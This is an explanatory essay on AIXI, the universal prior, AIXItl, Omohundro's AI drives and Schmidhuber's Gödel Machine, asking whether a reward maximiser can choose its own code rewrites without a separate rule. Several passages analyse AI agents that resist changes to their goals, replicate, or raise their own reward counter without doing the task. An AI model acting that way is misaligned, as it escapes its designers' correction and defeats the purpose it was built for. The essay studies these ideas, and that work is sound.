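# Can AIXI choose its own self-modifications without a separate self-improvement rule?

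## What are AIXI and self-modification?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts how a sequence will continue by weighing every program that could have produced it, with sequential decision theory, which picks actions for their long-run consequences. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as an ideal against which to compare agents that computers can run.

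Self-modification is when an agent changes its own program. An agent with access to its source code or hardware might make itself faster, adopt a better way of choosing actions, or alter its goals. Some designs include a self-improvement rule, a test that a proposed change to the program (a "rewrite") must pass before the agent carries it out. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, for example, requires a proof that the rewrite is useful. AIXI has no such rule, only a single formula for choosing actions.

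### Agents, environments and expected reward

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the framework, in which an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action.

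The agent runs for m cycles and tries to maximise its total reward over all of them. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward is a 1 for each win. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, because almost every move earns no immediate reward.

If the agent knows the probability μ of every percept, given the history and its action, then planning is a matter of working backwards. In the last cycle the best action is the one with the highest expected reward: each possible reward times its probability, added up. In the cycle before that, the agent adds to each possible reward the value of the situation that follows, on the assumption that it will act as well as possible there. Repeating the step back to the present gives

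$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{o,r} \mu(o,r \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,o\,r)\,\bigr]$$

where h is the history, a an action, o an observation and r a reward, and V is zero once the agent's life is over. The formula maximises over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over percepts, which it does not. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax search. V is an example of a value function, a formula for the expected future reward (or, more generally, utility) of following a policy from a given history; here the policy is the best one available.

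### The universal prior

An agent in an unknown environment has no μ to put into the formula. A Bayesian agent instead considers many hypotheses about the environment and gives each a prior weight. After every percept, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the percept, so hypotheses that predicted well gain weight relative to those that predicted badly. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The Bayesian method does not specify which hypotheses to include or what their prior weights should be.

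Solomonoff's universal prior includes every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. A program q acts as an environment by reading actions and printing percepts. It runs on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program. If q is ℓ(q) bits long, its weight is 2 to the power of −ℓ(q), which is the chance that fair coin flips would spell out q. A program of 10 bits has weight 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight. The coding ensures that no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. The environments to which an agent gives non-zero probability form its hypothesis class. Strictly, AIXI's class contains all lower semicomputable environments, which are those whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come.

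The universal prior predicts well when the predictor's actions don't affect the data. Solomonoff proved that if a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, the expected squared errors of the prior's forecasts, summed over all time, are at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Since this total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero, and they do so sooner when the source is simple.

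### AIXI's action formula

AIXI is the planner described above with the universal mixture in place of the unknown μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle k it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

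The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum includes every environment program q that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, prints exactly the percepts under consideration, from the first cycle to the last. Some of those percepts are already in the past, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts the actual history. AIXI's learning consists of this elimination. The weights of the remaining programs add up to the probability of that particular future, up to a constant factor that does not affect the choice. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

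The expression in square brackets is the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums to its left are those of expectimax search, and "arg max" means that AIXI outputs the action that gives the maximum.

For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The action "left" earns a reward of 0.3 under both programs. The action "right" earns nothing if the shorter program is the true environment and 1 if the longer one is. With one cycle remaining, AIXI chooses "left", because its expected reward is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for "right". With two cycles remaining, playing "left" twice earns 0.6, but playing "right" first reveals which program is true. With probability 0.2, the agent earns 1 in both cycles by playing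 "right" again. With probability 0.8, it earns nothing in the first cycle, then switches to "left" and earns 0.3. The expected total is 0.64, so AIXI plays "right" first.

Many learning algorithms need a separate rule that makes them occasionally try untested actions. AIXI's expected reward already includes the value of what it would learn from an action, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the agent as resolving the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly. The idea that AIXI could do without a self-improvement rule rests on similar reasoning, since its expected reward would also include the value of modifying itself.

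### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when environments are weighted by the universal prior. Shane Legg and Hutter used this weighted average of reward over all computable environments as a formal measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. An agent with prior knowledge of a particular environment could still beat AIXI there. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody should want AIXI to operate, although Google's system would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

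No agent, including AIXI, can have the stronger guarantee that its average reward will approach the best possible in every computable environment. Hutter shows this with two environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to reward forever, and taking action 1 first leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the effects are reversed. Whichever action an uninformed agent takes first, that action leads to a permanent loss of reward in one of the two environments.

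Later work undermined much of the remaining case for AIXI's optimality. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that differs from it, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy forever after the first point where the two differ and gives the rival nothing. No rival can therefore do at least as well in every environment, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

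Leike and Hutter's second result concerns the choice of universal machine. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so there are many universal priors. In prediction, the choice adds only a bounded number of errors, but it can determine how an agent behaves. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They then build a prior that gives this environment very high weight. It is still a universal prior because it gives every computable environment some weight. An agent that follows π never gets evidence against this environment, because the environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions until the agent departs from π. AIXI with this "dogmatic" prior follows π unless the reward it expects from π falls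 below a small threshold set in advance.

The policy π might never change the agent's own code. In that case, even if AIXI's actions could change its code, AIXI with the dogmatic prior would make no rewrites, however useful, as long as π kept earning adequate reward. Whether AIXI would choose good rewrites therefore depends on its prior.

AIXI does keep one guarantee about learning, which is that its predictions of the reward from its own policy converge to the truth as it follows that policy. It may not learn what the actions it never takes would have brought. Ten years later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that AIXI with a bad universal prior may never come to act optimally, and that additional exploration can fix this. However, Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an agent with such added exploration, must take exploratory actions that it predicts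 are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then an environment could run a copy of that program and give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as the copy does, and reward 1 forever once it does anything else. This environment is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses with some fixed positive weight w. Since it is deterministic and fits everything AIXI sees, departing from the policy always has an expected value of at least w. But AIXI's estimate of the value of following its own policy converges to the true value, 0, so it eventually falls below w. AIXI would then depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

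Approximation is possible in a weak sense. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that approach it, even though nobody can tell how good the current guess is. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter showed that his original infinite-lifetime version is not. They also showed that a variant with a slightly different value function is limit computable if it accepts actions within a small margin of the best, because it then doesn't have to decide whether two actions are exactly tied.

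### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable substitute for AIXI is AIXItl, which limits the programs it considers to length l and to t steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's formula sums over candidate environments. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the admissible programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest self-assigned rating.

In each cycle, each candidate must therefore output an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Without a further check, the scheme would favour candidates that output huge estimates. Hutter admits a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior, in any cycle and after any history. That true value is incomputable, but programs can approach the best attainable value from below. So, given enough time, some candidates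 have estimates that are provably never too high and are as close to the best attainable value as desired.

The algorithm begins with a single long search through every bit string of a chosen length, which Hutter calls l_P, to find valid proofs that a program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs with such proofs, except those longer than l. It then modifies each remaining program so that, if the program has not answered within t steps in a cycle, it outputs a rating of zero and an arbitrary action.

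AIXItl then runs in cycles. In each cycle, it feeds the history to all surviving programs, compares their ratings, takes the action of the program with the highest rating, and receives the next percept. The program in charge can change from cycle to cycle, but the selection procedure stays the same, so AIXItl never rewrites itself. Its proofs show that a program's ratings are not too high, whereas the Gödel Machine's proofs show that a rewrite is beneficial.

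Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is never lower than that of any program within the length limit l and time limit t that provably never overstates its expected reward. The proof must have length l_P or less. The initial search for such proofs takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each later cycle takes time of order 2^l · t. For l = 100 bits, 2^l is about 10³⁰. The initial search typically takes far longer than a cycle, because a proof about a program is much longer than the program.

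The guarantee also has gaps that more speed would not fix. AIXItl will never use a program that lacks a short proof that its ratings are valid, even if the program acts very well. One program may also take over in the middle of a plan that another began.

### Learning, rewriting and building a successor

People use "self-improvement" for at least three different things, and a good deal of the argument about AIXI turns on keeping them apart.

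An agent can get better at its task by learning, without rewriting itself. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state and adjusts the entries as rewards come in. Its behaviour changes as it learns, so a robot that turned left at a junction on Monday may turn right there on Friday. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that its policy nevertheless stays the same, because a policy in their sense maps whole histories to actions. The policy included turning right after a history like Friday's from the beginning, and the table is only a way of working out that action. AIXI and the programs that approximate it also learn in this sense. Hutter reports that one such program, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker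 and Pacman without knowing the rules beforehand.

Self-modification changes the agent's own program. Everitt and colleagues model it by splitting each action into two parts, an ordinary action on the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The name can be a computer program, which an interpreter turns into the policy it computes. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself. In a parallel model, the second part of the action names a new utility function, the agent's formula for what counts as success, and changing this goal also changes the agent's behaviour. The model covers accidents as well as deliberate edits. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock.

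Many programs compute the same policy, some faster than others, so a rewrite can speed up an agent without changing what it would do after any history. There are also more policies than programs, so some policies have no program. AIXI is one of these. As defined, it has no code to rewrite, so any discussion of AIXI modifying itself must be about either a computable approximation or an enlarged model in which the agent's machinery is part of the environment. Hutter's original framework separates the agent from the environment by giving each a working memory that the other cannot access.

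Lastly, an agent can build a successor, a second machine that acts in the world beside it or in its place. The builder's own program may stay the same. For AIXI, a successor is in one way the easier case, because the new machine is part of the environment and AIXI's hypotheses already cover how computable objects there behave. It is harder in another way, because the builder must predict the choices of an agent that may be as capable as itself or more so.

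Hutter conjectured that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably improve itself, "since this helps to increase reward", and would probably replicate if it believed that its descendants would serve its goals. Both conjectures appear in a list of open social questions, many of which he described as essentially unexplored.

AIXI chooses every action to maximize expected reward under a universal prior. Can an agent that works this way also choose useful changes to its own code, or does it need a separate self-improvement rule to select them?

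## Why might maximising reward be enough?

AIXI might not need a separate self-improvement rule, because an agent changes its own program through ordinary actions. A robot, for example, can move its arm and fingers to connect a cable to its own control computer and type a command. It will collect more reward for the rest of its life if the new program works better than the old one, and less if the new program crashes. An agent that ranks all its actions by expected total reward therefore ranks rewrites too, and it will make a rewrite when no other action has a higher expected reward.

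A separate test could never help by the agent's own estimates, because it would either force the agent to take an action with lower expected reward or block only rewrites that the agent would have rejected anyway. Those estimates could be wrong, and a test might catch some of the errors. But an agent with evidence that it tends to overestimate the reward from rewrites could correct for this when it calculates their expected reward.

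### Hutter's two statements

Hutter connected reward with self-improvement in two papers from February 2012. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a humanoid robot, similar to Honda's ASIMO, with AIXI as its brain. The robot's actions control its loudspeaker, the motors in its limbs and possibly some of its internal functions. Its reward combines its own condition, such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. Hutter conjectures that this robot would improve itself, and the only reason he gives is that doing so would increase its reward.

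Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks much the same questions about a virtual world of competing software agents whose computing power keeps growing. He expects competition to make these agents more intelligent, until the society consists of agents that aim to be AIXI and fall short only because of limited computing power. He asks whether these "sub-AIXIs" will improve themselves and again answers "likely yes", for the same reason.

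The second wording is more accurate because AIXI already has the maximum score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and no change to how it chooses actions could raise that score. Hutter explains this upper limit with chess. A player that searched every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, so nobody could improve its strategy. No computer can complete that search, so real chess programs fall short of the limit and programmers can keep improving them. Like a real chess program, a sub-AIXI falls short of its limit. It may have a slow algorithm or a poor approximation of the universal prior, and it could gain reward by replacing either.

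The statement about the robot can still be true in two ways. The robot might improve its body, for example by fitting a larger battery, which in AIXI's formula is like any other change in the environment. Or it might improve its program. That program would have to be a computable approximation of AIXI, so the robot would be a sub-AIXI.

Neither paper derives the answer. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter says that some of his questions have "partial and informal discussions and plausible answers". Researchers had rigorously answered a couple of the questions, and most were still open.

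### Omohundro's argument from almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued more broadly, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their goals. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement does not depend on the system's goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Most of the robot's actions affect one move or one game, but a more efficient algorithm or a faster way of learning would improve its play in every later game. The same holds for robots that prove theorems or earn money. A self-modification can therefore be worth far more than an ordinary action, even if it takes a long time to prepare. A bad one can do equally lasting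 damage, so Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before changing anything.

Omohundro also explains how a system could choose among rewrites without a special procedure. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he says that decisions about a program are "themselves economic decisions", because the system must use limited resources under uncertainty. For example, a system might have to divide a fixed amount of memory between two programs so as to minimise their total running time. If another megabyte would save the first program three seconds, and losing a megabyte would slow the second by only one second, the system should move a megabyte from the second to the first. It should keep moving memory until an extra megabyte would save the same time in either program. Omohundro applies the same reasoning to how much time a system spends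 learning, compiling its code and proving theorems. In each case, the system's ordinary utility function determines how it should reorganise itself.

Goal preservation follows from the same calculation. If an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them, its later actions will destroy what it now values. It therefore has a strong reason to reject the change. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

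- An agent's goal might refer to its own goal. If it wants its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should overwrite that function.
- A utility function might take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and showing this to its opponents, because the threat of retaliation would then be credible.

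Omohundro doubts that restrictions on self-modification would work for long. A system that cannot edit its code could build a second machine to do the work, or write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and make its changes there. A separate self-improvement rule might fail in the same way if it applied only to edits of the agent's own source code. Whenever the rule blocked a change that the agent expected to be useful, the agent would have a reason to get the same benefit another way.

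Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will come to behave as if they maximise expected utility is contested. He argues that any other behaviour leaves them open to losing resources for nothing. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument of this type, and Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in the wider theory, including self-referential contradictions and a poor fit with messy human motives. This dispute matters less for AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition, so only the later step, from maximising expected reward to making useful rewrites, has to hold.

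### A worked choice

Suppose that an agent can keep its present code or install a rewrite. If it keeps the code, it expects a total reward of 6 over the rest of its life. The rewrite would bring a total of 8 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the agent gives it a probability p of working. The expected reward from installing it is

$$p \times 8 + (1-p) \times 0 = 8p$$

If p is 0.7, installing the rewrite is worth 5.6, so the agent keeps its present code. If p is 0.8, installing it is worth 6.4, so the agent installs it. The two options are equally good when 8p = 6, or p = 0.75. This threshold follows from the three values, so nobody has to write it into the agent as a rule for approving rewrites. It would change if the values did. If the present code were worth only 4, for instance, the agent would accept any rewrite with a more than 50% chance of working.

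AIXI would get p from the universal prior. In the earlier example, the two environment programs that fitted the history had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the rewrite works only under the shorter program, p is 0.8 and the agent installs it. If it works only under the longer one, p is 0.2, so the rewrite is worth 1.6 and the agent rejects it.

The calculation can also make the agent cautious. Suppose that p is 0.7 and that the agent can first test the rewrite on a copy of itself and learn for certain whether it works. With probability 0.7, the trial succeeds and the agent installs the rewrite, earning a reward of 8. With probability 0.3, it fails and the agent keeps its old code, earning 6. The expected total is 5.6 + 1.8 = 7.4, compared with 6 for doing nothing, so the agent should run the trial if doing so loses less than 1.4 in reward. Even when p is 0.8 and the agent would install the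 rewrite untested, a trial raises the expected total from 6.4 to 7.6, so the agent should run it if doing so loses less than 1.2.

Searching for a proof is another way to get information before acting. The agent in *Goedel Machines* might spend ten years building faster hardware, but only after proving that this would raise its expected reward. A reward maximiser could search for such a proof when it expected the search to be worth the time, and otherwise act without one. The strongest form of the argument therefore accepts that testing and proof are useful, and denies only that a designer has to make them compulsory.

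### What the argument assumes

The worked choice took the values 6 and 8 and the probability p as given, and it assumed that the agent would compare the right things. An agent can choose useful rewrites in this way only if four premises are true:

1. The agent's hypotheses represent the effect of an action on its own later behaviour.
2. The agent judges the resulting future by its present goals.
3. The agent can compute, or at least estimate, the values that it compares.
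4. Some available rewrite beats the present code.

Suppose an agent believes its present code will choose all its later actions, whatever it does now. It will predict the same future behaviour whether or not it installs the rewrite. Both options will seem worth 6, and the agent will miss both the chance of 8 and the risk of 0. More intelligence in other respects would not help, because its hypotheses leave out the rewrite's effect on its later actions. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises this objection to reward maximisers in general, suggesting that such an agent may be unable to protect or improve its own hardware because it does not model itself. Hutter asks whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes parts of its own algorithm, but he doesn't answer.

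An agent that predicts its later behaviour correctly can still go wrong if it evaluates that behaviour by the wrong goal. Suppose a rewrite replaces the agent's goal with one that is easy to satisfy. The future after the rewrite might be worth 10 by the new goal but 1 by the current goal, while keeping the old code is worth 6 by the current goal. An agent that used the new goal to evaluate the rewrite would install it, even though its current goal favours keeping the old code. Omohundro assumes that a rational agent would use its current goal. Everitt and colleagues show that this depends on the design of the agent's value function, so a designer who wants the agent to preserve its goal has to design the value function to ensure it.

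Preserving the goal also does not guarantee that its designers will like the agent's rewrites. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot counts its wins in an internal register, and its goal is to make that number as large as possible. It can increase the number without playing, and its goal has not changed. Similarly, a rewrite is "useful" to AIXI if it increases AIXI's total reward, whether or not it makes AIXI better at the task people built it for.

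Having to estimate values causes another problem, because estimating takes time. An agent could think about whether to rewrite itself, then about whether that thinking was worthwhile, and so on without end. Omohundro replies that the regress stops because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thinking. That is true of the actual values, but the agent still has to find out when it has reached that point, and it must start with an estimation method it did not choose. The theoretical result he offers as a framework, an algorithm Hutter published in 2002, also relies on a separate test. It runs the best method found so far while searching for a proof that another method is better. For large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible algorithm.

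Finally, by AIXI's own estimates, a replacement program could at best do as well as AIXI already does, so it has nothing to gain from a rewrite. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, similarly argues that under some usual assumptions agents will not change their utility functions when given the chance. An ideal agent might still gain from a rewrite if others could read its code. For example, it might adopt a desire for revenge to deter an attack. But in Hutter's framework the environment receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot reward AIXI for having different code.

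One agent can't easily satisfy the last two premises completely. AIXI's definition gives it the exact expected reward of every action under its prior, but leaves it no better way of choosing actions to adopt. A sub-AIXI can improve a lot, but the limits that leave it room to improve also affect its estimates of what a rewrite is worth. If it estimates p at 0.8 when an accurate calculation would give 0.7, it will install a rewrite it should have rejected.

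## How does the Gödel Machine choose its rewrites?

The Gödel Machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability. The machine uses similar self-reference, because its proofs are about the program that is searching for them.

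The machine's initial program has two parts that run in parallel. The solver acts in the environment and can use any method, such as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, that would rewrite the machine's code, and for a proof that running switchprog is better than not running it. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs switchprog, which can replace the solver, the proof searcher and even the requirement for a proof.

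### The machine's goal

AIXI's formula counts cycles of action and percept, and the computation between them costs nothing. The Gödel Machine's clock counts individual hardware operations, so thinking uses up part of the machine's life. At each step, the hardware has a state s, which includes everything in its memory and therefore its current program p. The machine's goal is a utility function u, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of its life:

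$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at step τ, T is the last step, and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The machine may know only that μ belongs to some set M of possible distributions. A designer can choose a different goal, such as maximizing the worst-case reward, as long as a formal language can express it.

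Since u depends on the state of the hardware, it can give different values to two programs that choose the same actions at different speeds. The faster program may collect its rewards earlier and have more time left for other tasks. AIXI's formula includes only actions and percepts, so it cannot express this advantage.

### The axioms

The searcher derives its proofs from a set of axioms, 𝒜, which the designer includes in the initial program. The axioms cover:

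- How each hardware operation changes the state. For example, the pointer that marks the machine's place in its program might move forward by one at every step unless the program calls for a jump.
- The costs of computing and acting, and the rewards that certain inputs bring. The total reward might rise by 3, for example, whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- How the environment may respond to the machine's outputs.
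- The initial state of the machine, including the full text of its initial program.
- The utility function.
- The standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation.

Schmidhuber notes that a program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, since some programs can print their own text.

The axioms about the environment serve the same purpose as AIXI's hypothesis class and prior. The axioms can be very weak, allowing every computable distribution, or so strong that they determine every future input. Schmidhuber's intermediate options include the Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that take a long time to compute.

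The axioms let the machine prove statements about uncertain events. In one example, whenever certain bits appear in its memory and input, there is a moment within the next 15,597 steps when a particular input has a probability above 99.8%. The input might not appear, but the statement about its probability follows with certainty from the axioms.

### How the machine searches for proofs

Schmidhuber's searcher tests "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can sometimes write a very long proof, so this can be much quicker than generating every possible proof in order of length, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

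A proof technique has six special instructions. Four edit the proof by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, deleting a theorem to free memory, or recording an observed fact about the machine's current state. None of these can add an invalid step, so the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof separately. The other two choose a candidate switchprog and check whether the last theorem proved justifies running it.

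Recording observed facts saves effort because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. But some parts of the memory change while the machine is reading them, so it records a value only after checking that the value will stay the same for long enough.

The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability P that the designer assigns to each one. The search runs in phases, and in phase i, every technique w with a probability of at least 2^(−i) runs for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. If it needs 1,000 steps to finish its proof, it succeeds in phase 13, when it gets 1,024. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so all the techniques together run for at most 16,382 steps during the first 13 phases.

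Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique w finds proofs quickly, the search takes longer by at most a constant factor of about 1/P(w), where P(w) is the technique's probability, however difficult the proofs become. But in a language with ten equally likely instructions, a technique 50 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the search could take around 10⁵⁰ times as long as the technique. The guarantee therefore doesn't make the initial searcher practical, although the machine may later find a proof that justifies replacing it.

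### The target theorem

The machine runs switchprog only after proving a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u\bigl[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\bigr] \;>\; u\bigl[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

Switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If the machine sets it to 1, switchprog takes control; otherwise, the current program p continues. The symbol ⊕ means that only this bit of the state changes. The left side is therefore the expected utility of switching at time t₁, and the right side is that of not switching.

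The theorem has to refer to a specific time because the machine keeps running while it searches for a proof. When it finds one, it checks whether it can still set the bit before t₁. If so, it sets the bit, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. Otherwise, it continues as before.

To prove the theorem, the machine only needs to show which expected utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this will save far more time over the machine's life than the rewrite takes, whatever the total reward is.

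Small rewrites should generally be easier to justify than complete ones. Suppose it is 8 pm, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to plan the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should change its policy to leave now and work out the details later. Other possible rewrites include giving the proof searcher a different share of the computing time or making the solver carry out informative experiments. If the environment rewards only one simple action, repeated as fast as possible, the machine might even delete its proof searcher to save time.

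Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine can then make any rewrite that it proves will not reduce its expected utility. This helps when the machine can prove that a rewrite does no harm but cannot prove that it brings a gain. It also permits rewrites that leave expected utility unchanged.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

The machine runs the first switchprog for which it proves the target theorem. By Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, if the axioms are consistent, running that switchprog has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another, possibly larger, improvement.

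If the machine does not switch, its current program keeps running, including the proof searcher, which might later find and carry out a better rewrite. The expected utility of not switching therefore already includes every later rewrite the searcher would make, as well as the utility lost while waiting for it. The machine adopts the present candidate only if it can prove that switching now has a higher expected utility than not switching.

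For example, suppose the current code would earn 6 if the machine never changed it. The searcher has found rewrite A, which would earn 8, and would later find rewrite B, which would earn 9 minus whatever the machine loses by waiting. If that loss is 0.5, not switching is worth 8.5, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine should wait for B. If the loss is 2, not switching is worth 7, and A is better. A might also leave the proof searcher in place, which would add to A's value because the machine could still find B afterwards.

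The expected utility of switching to a new program accounts for everything that program would do, including any later changes it would make to itself. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no further rule to judge its rule for rewriting, because one proof covers all levels of rewriting at once.

### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the current searcher would go on to find, not with every program that could exist. If the searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else in the machine's lifetime, even a tiny improvement counts as globally optimal. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the optimality is relative to the initial proof searcher. In *Introduction*, their overview of a book with a chapter on the machine, Wang and Goertzel describe the machine more cautiously as "theoretically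 optimal under certain assumptions".

The result is also relative to the utility function. If the designer rewards the wrong thing, the machine will choose rewrites that provably serve that wrong goal. It can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the existing one.

The axioms matter just as much. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that they are consistent, meaning they lead to no contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. If an axiom overstates the reliability of a memory chip, the machine could validly prove that it should store its whole program on that chip, then lose the program when the chip fails. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic version should treat its hardware as error-prone. That version could show only that a statement is true with some probability.

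The machine also misses useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the target theorem for a good rewrite could be one of them. Schmidhuber accepts that some environments and utility functions would prevent the machine from ever proving a target theorem. Even when a proof exists, the machine may lack the time or memory to find it.

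Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel Machine does not need such a method, because it deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime and can ignore the cases it cannot settle.

He also argues that these limits should not worry anyone, because if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is true if the aim is certainty. But programmers regularly install software after testing it, without proof that it will help, and much of it helps.

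Michael Zhang, writing as a PhD student in Toronto, objects that the design leaves its hardest part, the proof searcher, unexplained. He argues that the solver is only a starting point, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the searcher, and assuming one that can work out expected utility "almost feels like cheating". Schmidhuber does specify a searcher, so the design is complete in theory, but Zhang's objection is fair against any claim that it is a practical way to build an intelligent machine.

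### Comparison with a reward maximiser

Both AIXI and the Gödel Machine aim to maximise expected utility. AIXI does so with every action it takes, whereas the Gödel Machine starts with a solver that may act badly and applies its proof test only to rewrites. The important difference for self-modification is what each of them needs before it changes its code. A reward maximiser installs a rewrite when

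$$E[\text{utility} \mid \text{rewrite}] > E[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep the code}]$$

The Gödel Machine installs it when the searcher has found, in time to act on it, a proof that

$$\mathcal{A} \vdash \bigl(E[\text{utility} \mid \text{rewrite}] > E[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep the code}]\bigr)$$

where the symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows from the axioms on its left. The machine does not need a proof in order to keep its code. If it cannot prove which option is better, it carries on with its current program.

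In the earlier example, where keeping the code is worth 6 and a rewrite that works is worth 8, a reward maximiser only has to calculate that p, the probability that the rewrite works, is above 0.75. The Gödel Machine must prove this from its axioms, although it doesn't need to know p's exact value. The 6 must include anything the machine would gain from later rewrites. If p is exactly 0.75, the relaxed target theorem allows the rewrite but the original doesn't.

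Requiring a proof can prevent mistakes. A reward maximiser that estimates p at 0.8 when it should be 0.7 will install the rewrite and lose 0.4 compared with keeping its code. A Gödel Machine with true axioms can't make this mistake, because it can't prove that p is above 0.75.

The requirement can also block good rewrites. If p is 0.9, the rewrite is worth 7.2, but a Gödel Machine that cannot find a proof will keep its code and miss a gain of 1.2. Whether the requirement helps on balance depends on how often the agent would otherwise overestimate bad rewrites and how often it cannot find a proof for good ones.

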